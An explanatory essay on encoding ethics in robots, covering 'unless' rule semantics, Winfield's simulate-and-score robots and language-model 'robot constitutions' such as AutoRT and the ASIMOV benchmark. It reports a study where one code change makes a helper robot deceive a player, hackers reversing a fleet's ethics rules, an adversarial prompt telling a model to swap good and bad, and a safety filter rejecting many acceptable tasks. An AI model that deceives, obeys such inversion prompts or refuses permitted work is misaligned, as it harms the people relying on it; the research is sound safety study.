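This translation treats each "unless" as an exception to the clause before it, which I'll call the nested reading, so distress makes a difference only if the user is also undressed. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, the software instead tests the last "unless" first and ignores the earlier ones if its condition holds. Both readings give the same result for the curtain rule, because the robot opens the curtains for a dressed user whether or not the user is distressed.

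The readings differ when the last clause adds something new. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the robot warns a distressed user before opening the curtains. If the user is distressed but dressed, the robot gives the warning when it tests the last clause first, but not under the nested reading. Casadei and colleagues describe the rule in a sentence that fits the first reading and a formula that fits the second.

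The order of a rule's clauses matters more when one of them protects someone from injury than when the wrong order would only cause an unnecessary warning. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. The last clause makes the robot suspend the session and alert a nurse if the exercises have caused a physical problem.

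De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to reach the last clause only after it has encouraged the patient, to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily. A patient who completes every repetition and then feels dizzy would therefore not trigger that clause. The robot would show the next exercise a minute later, unless another part of its software intervened. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe problems to the robot's main program. A separate rule about physical problems would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on how many repetitions the patient had done.

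### "Spare living creatures" with exceptions

For the delivery robot in the corridor, the collision rule could take the same form:

```
WHEN a living creature is in the robot's path
THEN stop within 1 second
UNLESS the creature is an insect, IN WHICH CASE drive on
UNLESS stopping would endanger a person, IN WHICH CASE push the creature gently aside
```

I have replaced "spare" with "stop" because the robot controls whether it stops, but not whether a cat runs into it. Getir Yaman and colleagues' language also requires a time limit on every prohibition, so "do not collide" would have to become something like "do not collide for the next ten seconds".

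The robot now drives over ants and stops for cats. Suppose it is carrying a defibrillator to a patient and a cat is blocking the way. If the software tests the last clause first, the robot pushes the cat aside. Under the nested reading, danger to a person is an exception only to the clause about insects, so the robot would gently push an ant aside but stop for the cat while the patient died.

Testing the last clause first has its own problem, because a crawling baby is a living creature too and the robot would push the baby aside. A revised rule avoids both mistakes:

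```
WHEN a living creature other than an insect is in the robot's path
THEN stop within 1 second
UNLESS the creature is not a person and stopping would endanger someone,
IN WHICH CASE push it gently aside
```

With only one "unless", the two readings agree. The clause has to say "gently" because the original rule no longer applies to the animal. The robot still can't follow the rule until somebody supplies the following:

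| Words in the rule | What the robot needs |
|---|---|
| Living creature | Categories the classifier can recognise, and how confident it must be |
| Insect | A size limit or an image test, and a decision about spiders and snails, which are not insects |
| In the robot's path | A distance, and a prediction of where the creature will move |
| Stop | A speed that counts as stopped, and brakes that can reach it within a second |
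| Not a person | How small the chance of a baby must be before the robot may push |
| Endanger someone | Information about the emergency, and how likely and serious the harm must be |
| Gently | A maximum speed and force |

A manufacturer can change these values without rewording the rule, as with a rulebook's metrics. The confidence level is especially easy to overlook. If the classifier outputs only "person: no" when there is a 2 per cent chance of a baby, the robot applies the rule as if no baby were there. The language accepts numbers as well as yes-or-no values, so a builder could instead give the rule the probability and forbid pushing when it is above, say, one in a million. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the language.

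### How the software finds conflicts

People from different fields may write rules that the robot can't follow together. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that looks for such conflicts. The tool translates each rule into a mathematical description of the sequences of events the rule allows, counting each passing second as an event. A program called a model checker then searches for a sequence in which two rules together leave the robot with no permitted next step.

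In one example, the first rule requires the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and the second forbids this if the user is undressed. The checker reports the sequence that leads to the conflict: a request, an undressed user, and three seconds passing. The robot must then open the curtains before any more time passes, but the second rule forbids it.

Other conflicts are harder for people to spot because the rules have different triggers. The 2025 paper describes a firefighting drone that must fly home within a minute if its battery is critically low and the air is below 25°C. Another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds an alarm. The checker found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, the drone can't obey both rules when the minute runs out 47 seconds later.

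The tool also reports redundant rules, which require nothing beyond what another rule already requires. For example, a rule that the robot must finish dressing the user is redundant if another rule requires it to finish within two minutes.

The software skips pairs of rules that have no events in common. If one expert forbids the delivery robot to "touch" a pet and another tells it to "push" a cat aside, the software won't find the conflict until someone gives both actions the same name. It also compares only two rules at a time. Suppose three rules require a robot to call a nurse before it moves a patient, move the patient before it opens the door, and open the door before it calls the nurse. The robot can follow any two of these rules, but not all three.

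### Testing the tools

Once the rules are consistent, the software can check a model of the robot against them. Engineers draw the control program as a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. The software then looks for any sequence of events that the model can produce but a rule forbids.

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the tools on the firefighting drone and the dressing robot. Five experts, with backgrounds including psychology, law, ethics and engineering, wrote 13 rules for the drone and 14 for the robot, and the researchers added the rest.

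| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the model | 2 | 5 |
| Rules that the model broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that all the reported conflicts and redundancies were real, but many had simple causes. Several experts had written much the same rule for the drone, and the dressing robot's conflicts came mainly from different names for the same ability. The tool is useful for tidying up rules from several authors, but these results are weaker evidence that it can uncover serious moral conflicts.

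The researchers checked only seven rules against the models. The others involved abilities that the modelled machines lacked, because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine extra abilities. Two of the seven failed. One rule required the drone to sound an alarm if its battery was low while a person was nearby and the heat was high, but the modelled drone flew home instead.

The dressing robot broke a rule about interrupted dressing, which gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt before the robot calls support. Its design also required any support call to go through within a minute. The checker found a case where the user falls and the dressing is interrupted before the call has gone through, so the design requires a call that the rule still forbids. A domain expert agreed to relax the one-minute deadline. The model can then satisfy the dressing rule, but help may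 take longer to reach someone who has fallen. Adding "unless the user has fallen" to the dressing rule would have been better.

The rule about falls contains a mistake that these checks can't find. It requires the robot to call support within a minute, unless the user doesn't consent, unless it is an emergency. The experts evidently wanted the robot to call in an emergency even without consent. But in this language, an "unless" clause with no response attached cancels the requirement, and the software tests the last clause first. In an emergency, a robot that called nobody would therefore comply with the rule. Adding "in which case call support" at the end would fix this.

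The checks for conflict and redundancy took at most 38 minutes for the full set of 21 rules. When the researchers multiplied all the deadlines by eight, the redundancy check didn't finish within six hours, because each extra second adds combinations of sensor readings to check. The researchers suggest using longer time steps where the deadlines allow it. With one-minute steps, a rule with limits of one minute and two hours would need 120 steps instead of 7,200. They expect most robots to have tens of rules rather than hundreds.

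### When a patient refuses medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule with a two-hour limit. In its hypothetical example, a care robot reminds a patient to take some medicine, and the patient refuses. The robot should leave the patient alone if autonomy takes priority, but make sure they take the medicine if preventing harm does.

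Under their rules, the robot's response to a refusal depends on the medicine. If it is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it and calls support immediately, which they define as within a minute. If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot waits two hours before doing so. For a vitamin tablet, the robot accepts the refusal and adds one to a count. After ten refusals in a row, it calls support and resets the count.

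Townsend and colleagues derive these rules using a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing something to acting on it. The robot handles the reminder and carries out the rules, while people decide beforehand which goal comes first. The case is hypothetical, and the researchers have yet to interview doctors, nurses and carers about it.

Dividing medicines by urgency is sensible, and it protects a patient who doesn't want a vitamin. But the rules don't specify how a robot should give an inhaler to someone who refuses it. Using force could injure the patient, and many legal systems let competent adults refuse even life-saving treatment. No clause requires the robot to check whether the patient understands the consequences of refusing, though most nurses would consider that first. A better rule would have the robot call support immediately and let a person decide whether to treat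 the patient.

The computer version also differs from the written one. The written rule has the robot wait two hours if the urgency is "moderate" or "low", but the code applies this exception only below "medium", so a moderately urgent medicine gets one minute. The code also lets the robot act at any time within the two hours instead of waiting for them to end. A conflict checker wouldn't detect either change, because the code is consistent, so someone has to compare the code with what the stakeholders agreed.

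A robot can face the same conflict when no medicine is involved. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a user who asks a robot to stop monitoring their vital signs while their health risk is high. The user also wants privacy and doesn't consent to the robot alerting anyone. Software can find this conflict before the robot encounters it, but people still have to decide whether privacy or safety should come first.

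### Putting the clauses into a working robot

In a short paper at the AAMAS 2026 conference, Casadei and colleagues propose turning SLEEC rules into robot software with context-oriented programming, in which a programmer writes several versions of an action and the software switches between them as circumstances change. For the curtains, the basic version opens them, a second refuses and explains why, and a third gives a warning and opens them. One component detects changes, such as the user getting undressed, and another activates the matching version so that it is ready when the request comes.

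This keeps each exception in its own piece of code, so a developer can find or replace it without rewriting the others. The method works with ROS, a common framework for robot software. Casadei and colleagues report no tests, so their paper doesn't show how well a robot performs with this method.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested a related method in simulation and on a real robot. A separate program monitors the robot and applies the nine rules, so developers can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot's main software. The robot followed the rules with almost no delay. This is good evidence that a robot can apply "unless" clauses quickly once it has the facts, but weaker evidence that it can tell an exhausted patient from an injured one.

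Developers can also use the rules during training. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistive robot whose training data is labeled to show which situations satisfy or break the rules. The same rules restrict the robot's actions when it is in use.

### Does the list of exceptions ever end?

The curtain rule could have many more clauses. Townsend and colleagues note that the robot can open the curtains for an undressed user at night if the lights are off, because nobody can see in. Under another of their rules, the robot must close the curtains before dressing someone, unless they are on the third floor or above. That exception needs its own exception if there is an office block across the street, and perhaps another for Sundays, when the offices are empty.

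Townsend and colleagues agree that nobody can complete such a list. They cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could formulate a fully qualified rule, let alone learn it or reason with it. They would stop adding clauses when more work no longer makes the stakeholders more confident in the rule. In the medication paper, they also offer a way to add exceptions but no assurance that they have found them all.

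A narrow task makes this less of a problem. A robot can only apply exceptions that depend on something it can detect or look up. The curtain rule uses two yes-or-no facts about the user, so the stakeholders can discuss all four combinations. Ten such facts would give 1,024 combinations and twenty would give more than a million, so discussing every combination works only for a small rule. It also doesn't answer the particularist's objection, because two situations that look identical to the robot may still call for different responses, for example when the robot doesn't know about the office block.

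Regular revision can deal with some of these cases. Suppose 1,000 dressing robots each receive three curtain requests a day, and one request in 10,000 needs an exception that nobody has written. A single household would make such a request about once in nine years, but the fleet would receive one every three or four days. If users report what went wrong, the developers can soon add the missing clause to every robot's rules.

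Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the first few users. A missing exception about curtains usually means embarrassment or a short argument with a robot, but one about medicine could mean a death, so the developers can't wait to learn about the gaps from complaints. They could have the robot call a person whenever a patient refuses a critical medicine, which would make many of the finer exceptions unnecessary. The delivery robot can't do this when a child runs out, but its default of stopping is nearly always right in that case. It also works indoors, where it will meet cats and dogs but probably no hedgehogs or farm animals, so its list can be fairly short.

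Revising a rule can also break cases that it used to handle correctly. If the developers insert the exception for dark rooms between the clauses about undress and distress, then under the nested reading, distress counts only if the room is dark. In a lit room, the robot would again refuse an undressed and highly distressed user, which is the harm that the distress clause was meant to prevent. If the software tests the last clause first, this change is harmless, but any new clause at the end overrides all the others. After each revision, the developers therefore need to recheck the old combinations of conditions as well as the new one.

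## Robots that simulate the harm before they act

Whoever writes a care robot's "unless" clauses has to think of each exception in advance. In 2014 Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory instead tried having a robot predict the outcome of each possible move and compare the outcomes. The robot bumps into someone when it predicts that doing so would prevent something worse, without consulting a list of circumstances in which bumping is allowed.

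### Simulate, score, choose

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) imagine a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its four possible moves and scores the danger to itself and the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision scoring 4.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
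| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

A robot that looked after only itself would go left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues add a rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it makes the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here, that means going right and bumping into the person. This behavior roughly matches Asimov's ban on letting humans come to harm through inaction.

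This is an override, but the rule doesn't account for how much safer the person would be. If driving into the hole lowered the person's danger from 0.2 to 0.1, the robot would do it. A strict rulebook has the same problem with tiny risks.

The robots in the experiment avoided this problem by scoring each move with a weighted sum of how close it took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot or anyone else, and how near it brought the robot to the others (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, 2015).

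### One robot in danger, then two

The experiment used e-pucks, small and simple mobile robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A tracking system supplied each robot's position, and a laptop ran the simulation at about 600 times real speed. Every half second, it could simulate about 30 possible moves for ten seconds each.

In the first trial, the robot was alone and always avoided the hole. In the second, another e-puck stood in for a person and drove straight at the hole, which it could not sense. In every run, the first robot left its route, headed the other one off and then carried on to its goal.

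The rescue worked because the second robot had its own collision avoidance and turned away when the first came close. A person might step round the robot and walk into the hole. More often, a person would see the hole and stop, and the robot would have bumped into them needlessly. The experiment's scale scores a collision at 4 and a fall at 10, so causing a collision to prevent a possible fall is worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is above 40 per cent. The 2014 robot couldn't make that comparison because it predicted only one future, in which the other robot kept going in a straight line.

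The third trial added a second stand-in for a person. Both started at the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, gives the exact counts for the 33 runs:

| Robots saved | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, the robot often had time to save one of the two e-pucks, but it started towards one, detected the danger to the other, and turned. Since it chose again every half second and the two options scored almost the same, a tiny change in the predictions could reverse its choice. Chance also contributed to the successes. The e-pucks never started at exactly the same moment or place, so the simulation sometimes showed one in danger first, and the robot was already heading towards it when it detected the danger to the other.

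### What a tie-break would change

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a rule for choosing between the two, but deliberately didn't. They thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and not just an engineering one. They also wanted to see what the robot would do in an evenly balanced dilemma.

That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone whether to save a child before an adult. It is less convincing when the two victims are identical, because almost any rule would have saved more of them. Engineering also still affected the choice without a rule, since the result depended on starting times and the half-second cycle.

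Going to the nearer victim should usually stop the dithering, because each step towards a victim makes that victim nearer still. This rule also ignores age and sex, which the German ethics commission forbids cars to use. A coin toss works only if the robot remembers the result. If it tossed again every half second, it would have a one-in-eight chance of getting the same victim four times in a row, which it would need for two seconds of steady progress.

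A commitment is a rule about when to switch. The robot keeps going towards its first choice unless

benefit of saving the other − benefit of saving the first > m

where m is a margin that the programmers set. Suppose saving either one is worth 10 and noise shifts each estimate by up to 0.5. The difference can then reach 1, so a margin of 2 would prevent dithering. If the first victim stopped by itself, the benefit of saving it would fall to 0 and the robot would switch at once.

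The robot would still have to rerun its simulation, because frequent updates corrected its prediction errors as it got closer. It would update the victim's position but keep its choice of victim. If that had worked in all 14 failed runs, the robot would have saved at least one victim every time. It could also still have saved both in the three lucky runs, since it could turn to the second victim once the first was safe.

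### The shell game

Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst later applied the method to NAO robots, humanoids 60 centimetres tall. An "ethical layer" simulates and scores the robot's options and can overrule its ordinary controller. Vanderelst and Winfield tested this layer in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), using a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball.

One NAO robot played the human and walked to one of two spots on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other, its assistant, knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five options: doing nothing, walking to either spot, and pointing to either spot. It assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed.

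A 2016 draft with the same title, also by Vanderelst and Winfield, gives the scoring formula:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance from the wrong spot, in metres. Someone standing on the wrong spot scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores nearly 1. The assistant's behaviour depends on whose q it tries to make as large as possible:

| What the assistant maximises | What it did |
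|---|---|
| The player's q | Pointed to the correct spot when the player was heading for the wrong one |
| Its own q | Went to the correct spot itself and got in the player's way |
| Minus the player's q | Pointed to the wrong spot when the player was heading for the correct one |

Changing one line of code turned a helpful robot into a competitive or deceptive one. Vanderelst and Winfield admit this is hardly surprising, because helping and cheating someone both require predicting what they will do. They worry about manufacturers who add subtle bad behaviour for profit, owners or engineers who choose bad settings, and above all hackers who alter the rules of a whole fleet of cars.

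They would give users no ethical settings, whereas Oliver Bendel wanted to let owners adjust a vacuum cleaner's morality from a menu. The disagreement stems partly from the difference between the machines, since a vacuum cleaner with a hacked menu may kill some spiders, while a hacked car can kill people.

Another proposed safeguard is to make the robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 draft, a robot that failed this check would shut down, but in the 2018 version it would keep running without its explicit ethics. Dropping the rules is safer than following them if someone has reversed them, but it also lets an attacker block the connection to switch off the rules that protect people. A car could instead stop somewhere safe, as German law requires when a driverless car cannot properly continue.

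The draft still supported building ethical robots, provided that laws governed their use. By 2018, Vanderelst and Winfield seriously doubted whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all. They argue that explicit ethics makes a robot easier to turn into a weapon, because a few rules control so much of its behavior. This is plausible for the assistant, which needed a model of how the player would respond to mislead the player. It is less persuasive for cars, because any driverless car has to predict pedestrians' movements to avoid hitting them. An attacker could reverse the penalty for hitting pedestrians even if the car had no separate ethical layer.

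Winfield (2025) said in a June talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, that ethical robots, by which he meant robots that reason explicitly about ethics, were not yet in use in the real world and seemed unlikely to be for some years. But prediction itself is common in vehicle planning, as in Wongpiromsarn's motorway simulation.

### Checking the code of ethics separately

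The 2014 robot combined ethics and ordinary goal-seeking in one weighted sum, which made the ethics hard to check. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the system to separate them. The simulation only predicts what would happen to whom, for example that a human would fall into the hole. A separate code of ethics ranks kinds of actor by priority, such as humans before robots, and gives each outcome a severity number.

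The program compares the harm to one kind of actor at a time, moving to the next kind only to break a tie, and adds up the harms within each kind. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, and each person is counted separately, the robot would bump into two people (8) to save one from falling into the hole (10), but it would not bump into three (12).

A model checker, the kind of program that York's researchers used on "unless" rules, then tested the code. It gave the code four actions to choose from and tried all 65,536 combinations of four possible outcomes for each action: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. In each combination, the code chose an action that put the human in the hole only if every other action did too.

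People can still fall in despite the proof. When Dennis and colleagues ran the program in a simulated world of 25 squares, with two people near a hole, one of them fell in about 72 per cent of the time. The robot's first move towards its goal had put the hole between the robot and that person. The program ranked its options correctly at every step, but it looked only one action ahead, so it couldn't detect that a harmless move would leave it with no good options later.

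Dennis and Winfield then worked with Bremner and others on a version for real NAO robots, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used Asimov's laws as a test code but did not endorse them. If all of the robot's ordinary options left the "human" in danger, a planner suggested three points where the robot could intercept the "human". In one demonstration, the "human" had ordered the robot to walk to a dangerous object and was also walking toward it. The robot first blocked the "human" and then obeyed the order.

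The formal check took under a minute when the robot had two options to compare. With three, the researchers gave up after a week. They then assumed that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is also safer than C. Each proof still took between 64 and 77 hours. Engineers run such checks before the robot goes into use, so the delay is tolerable, but the work grows quickly with each added option.

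Bremner and colleagues say that a proof like this can show only that a robot's "actions are taken for the right reasons", not that it always does the right thing. The proof covers the step from predicted outcomes to a choice, but not the sensors, the simulation, or the distance at which someone counts as being in danger. It would still hold if the classifier labeled a hedgehog as debris and the robot ran it over.

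A proof also can't show that the code of ethics is good. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. They had programmed it with the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. They had also given electric light a value of −1, because it uses energy, and people's safety a value of 10. People needed the light to find their way out, so the program treated it as a bad means to a good end and ruled it out.

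The program followed its principle exactly, and each line of the code looked sensible. Dennis and Fisher therefore think it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve the code. Developers should also check that the program does the right thing in specific situations where everybody agrees on the answer, for example that the house always evacuates people in a fire. For the delivery robot in the corridor, one such check could be that it never hits a child to avoid an animal.

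### A harm score for each kind of being

Winfield's 2014 robot had harm scores for only two parties, itself and a human. An ant would have been either missing from its simulation or counted as a person. For a robot to treat an ant and a child differently, its builder has to give each kind of being its own harm score.

Suppose the delivery robot can't stop in time. It can either drive on or scrape along the wall, which does damage worth 2. These scores are invented:

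| In the robot's path | Harm of driving on | Harm of scraping the wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 10 | 2 | Scrape the wall |
| Cat | 6 | 2 | Scrape the wall |
| Ant | 0.001 | 2 | Drive on |

If every living creature had the same score, the robot would damage itself to avoid an ant at a score of 10 and run over the child at 0.001.

The priority list of Dennis and colleagues can produce the same choices without a common scale if the builder ranks the kinds in the order child, cat, robot, ant. But their severity scores depend only on the outcome, not on who suffers it. A collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10, although a collision could crush an ant and a fall would probably leave it unhurt. A robot choosing between the two would crush the ant rather than let it fall. The score must therefore depend on both the being and the outcome.

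The simulation also needs a model of how each being moves. An e-puck turns away from an approaching robot, but a cat may bolt in any direction and a toddler may run towards the robot to look at it. Simulating ten possible reactions to each move would reach the 2014 limit of 30 simulations after three moves. Faster computers make this easier, but somebody still has to study how cats and toddlers behave around robots.

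Builders could base some of the scores on measurements, such as how hard the bumper presses on a dummy. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends starting such tests in simulation and using harmless substitutes in physical trials. It warns against presenting measured force as direct evidence of human injury. It also says that if someone steps in to prevent an accident, testers should report a rescue and not credit the robot. Measurements would help least with the ant, because its score depends mainly on whether ants can suffer and how much their suffering should count.

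## Written constitutions for robots run by language models

Winfield's method needs somebody to score every outcome for every kind of being. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply, has already learned much of what people think about such outcomes. If you ask one whether a robot should hit a child or scrape along a wall, it will almost certainly answer that the robot should scrape along the wall, although nobody gave it a harm score for either. Builders can therefore write a harm-avoidance rule in ordinary words and leave the model to apply it. Roboticists call a list of such rules a robot constitution.

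The model can read the list before it proposes tasks for the robot, or check a proposed task against the list before the robot moves. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can do the same with a picture from the robot's camera.

### AutoRT's ban on living things

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a constitution at both points in a system for collecting robot training data, which Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) describe in *AutoRT*. Over seven months, 53 one-armed robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. Each attempt went roughly like this:

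1. The robot found some objects, and a vision-language model described the scene.
2. A language model read the description and the constitution and proposed tasks, such as picking up a sponge.
3. The language model read the constitution again, this time with the list of proposals, and either assigned each task a method or rejected it with a reason.
4. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

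The constitution began with a version of Asimov's laws. The team removed the clause about harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little, and put self-protection above obedience. Safety rules came next. The first was "This robot shall not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things," and others excluded sharp and electrical objects.

The ban made sense for these robots because most of the attempts used a simple scripted grasp that succeeded 21 per cent of the time, which was too unreliable to try on an animal. In a home, however, a ban on tasks involving animals would stop a robot from feeding a cat or freeing one whose head was stuck in a bag.

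The ban also does not prevent collisions. Ahn and colleagues applied the constitution when the system chose tasks, but not while the robot drove between them. A robot could refuse every task involving a cat and still run over the cat's tail while driving to pick up a sponge.

The system didn't apply the ban literally either. Plants are living things, but the filter's instructions include a worked example in which watering a plant is acceptable, with a human operating the arm. When the researchers asked for gardening tasks, the model suggested watering plants and removing dead leaves. Most people would probably agree that the rule wasn't meant to forbid this, but someone who read only the constitution wouldn't know about the exception.

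### How much the filter caught

Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposed tasks and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of the 31, which raised the share of acceptable tasks from 88 to 93 per cent. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so most of its rejections were mistakes. The researchers prefer a filter that rejects too much to one that rejects too little, which is reasonable for collecting data. The 14 bad tasks that passed the filter were all meant for a human operator, who turned them down.

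In a harder test, the team set up five scenes with things the robots should leave alone, including people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. These are the shares of safe tasks among those that passed the filter:

| | Filter without the rules | Filter with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals made without the rules | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Proposals made with the rules | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

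The rules clearly helped at both stages, though the numbers are small and one in six accepted tasks was still unsafe. Using toy animals let the team test the rule without risk to real animals, but it makes the right answer less clear. Another worked example in the filter's instructions allows the robot to grab a teddy bear, so a model has to distinguish cuddly toys, which it may pick up, from lifelike ones, which it should treat as animals.

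### Rules from altered photographs

People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand, so it could only cover dangers they had thought of. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind later had models write the rules instead, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They use "semantic safety" to mean common-sense precautions that depend on what things are, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove.

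The researchers started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a way to make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The first model then proposed several jobs the robot might have there. For each job, it wrote good, neutral and bad instructions, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Swinging the chainsaw around is wrong for a robot butler clearing the table, but a demolition robot may use it to cut up a wooden structure. One of the rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

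This produces thousands of overlapping rules. To get a usable list, a model goes through them one at a time and adds a rule only if it covers something new and raises no ethical problem. In a companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used stories instead of photographs. They asked a model to recall moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction, when a robot or AI made an important decision, and to write rules that would have prevented the bad decisions, which gave more than 13,000 rules. When the team assembled a list of 128, the model accepted about 6 per cent of the candidates it considered. It rejected 1,446 for overlapping with other rules and 579 for ethical problems.

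To check an instruction, the model receives the constitution, an image and a description of the robot's job. It has to determine whether the instruction breaks the constitution, give a reason, cite the rule and suggest a safer alternative. Someone who disagrees can look up the cited rule and change it.

### How a model amends a rule

A generated rule will have gaps, just like a handwritten one. The researchers tried to close them by repeatedly asking a model for a situation in which following the rule would go wrong, then asking it to amend the rule to deal with that situation. In a variant, the model listed ethical problems with the rule instead of proposing a situation.

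One rule came from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play about a robot uprising: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Like the care-robot rules, it has an "unless" clause, and this exception is dangerous because a robot could hurt someone and claim self-defence. By the fifth amendment, the model had identified this loophole and ruled out self-defence "if it poses any risk of harm to a human".

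The new wording closes the loophole but is too strict. Almost any movement near people carries some risk, so a robot that took the words literally could not even step back from someone hitting it with a chair. A tiny risk to people would again outweigh everything else, as in a strict rulebook. A reviewer might replace "any risk" with "a significant risk", and the team wants people to review every constitution before anyone uses it.

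Another rule, which the researchers deliberately left empty, shows where repeated amendment tends to lead. It originally read, "Do what you think you should do as yourself in this situation." After ten amendments, it required the robot to consider long-term consequences, balance its duties and look for the least harmful outcome for everyone affected, "including non-human life". It also stated that some harm may be unavoidable. The model had added animals to the rule without specifying how much they should count. The amended rule resembles Ross's theory, which also lists duties without a method for weighing them.

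Sermanet and colleagues found that amended rules generally became wordier and more universal. This is almost the opposite of Richardson's method, which narrows a norm by adding details of who, where and how. "Spare living creatures" would probably change in the same way as the rules Sermanet and colleagues studied. Given the case of the robot that must push a cat aside to deliver a defibrillator, a model might first add "unless a person's life is in danger". After several more cases, it might settle on "minimise harm to living creatures", which covers every case only because it leaves each decision to whoever applies it.

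### Do the rules improve the model's judgement?

The same team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model's judgments match people's. Its questions come from the altered photographs, hospital reports of injuries, and invented dilemmas. The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for generating rules or training models. The part used for scoring has 2,273, of which people labelled 1,140 as desirable or not.

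The researchers compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now old. They also ran an adversarial version, in which the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. These are some of the results:

| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
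| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Do what a good person would do" and its converse, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from photographs | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 rules from photographs, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In ordinary use, the benefit is modest. The longest list in the table raised the model's score by about four percentage points over having no rules, and the unamended list of 32 lowered it. Some of the gain may come from the wording of the question. A model with a constitution was asked whether an instruction broke the rules, while a model without one was asked whether the instruction was undesirable, which the researchers admit is vaguer. When a team tries hundreds of lists on the same questions, the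 best score is also probably partly luck.

Amending a constitution doesn't reliably improve it either. Amendment helped the 32 rules considerably. A single amendment to Asimov's laws raised agreement from 91.0 to 95.8 per cent on the science-fiction questions, but the amended laws scored lower than the originals on the ASIMOV benchmark. A builder would need to test each amendment before adopting it.

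The science-fiction test was much smaller, with 264 answers to 51 questions. Three people judged each answer, and the main results include only the 189 on which all three agreed. The model matched the judges on 79.4 per cent of these without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with the best one, a difference of about 31 answers. The decisions the fictional machines made matched the judges only 21.2 per cent of the time. That figure is weak evidence about real AI, because the plots depend on machines causing trouble. Leaving out the disputed answers removes many of the cases where a robot would most need guidance.

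### Short rules or long ones?

Without the adversarial prompt, short general rules did as well as long specific ones. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3 per cent. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that this reflects the model more than the rule, since three words can't add much to what was already in the model.

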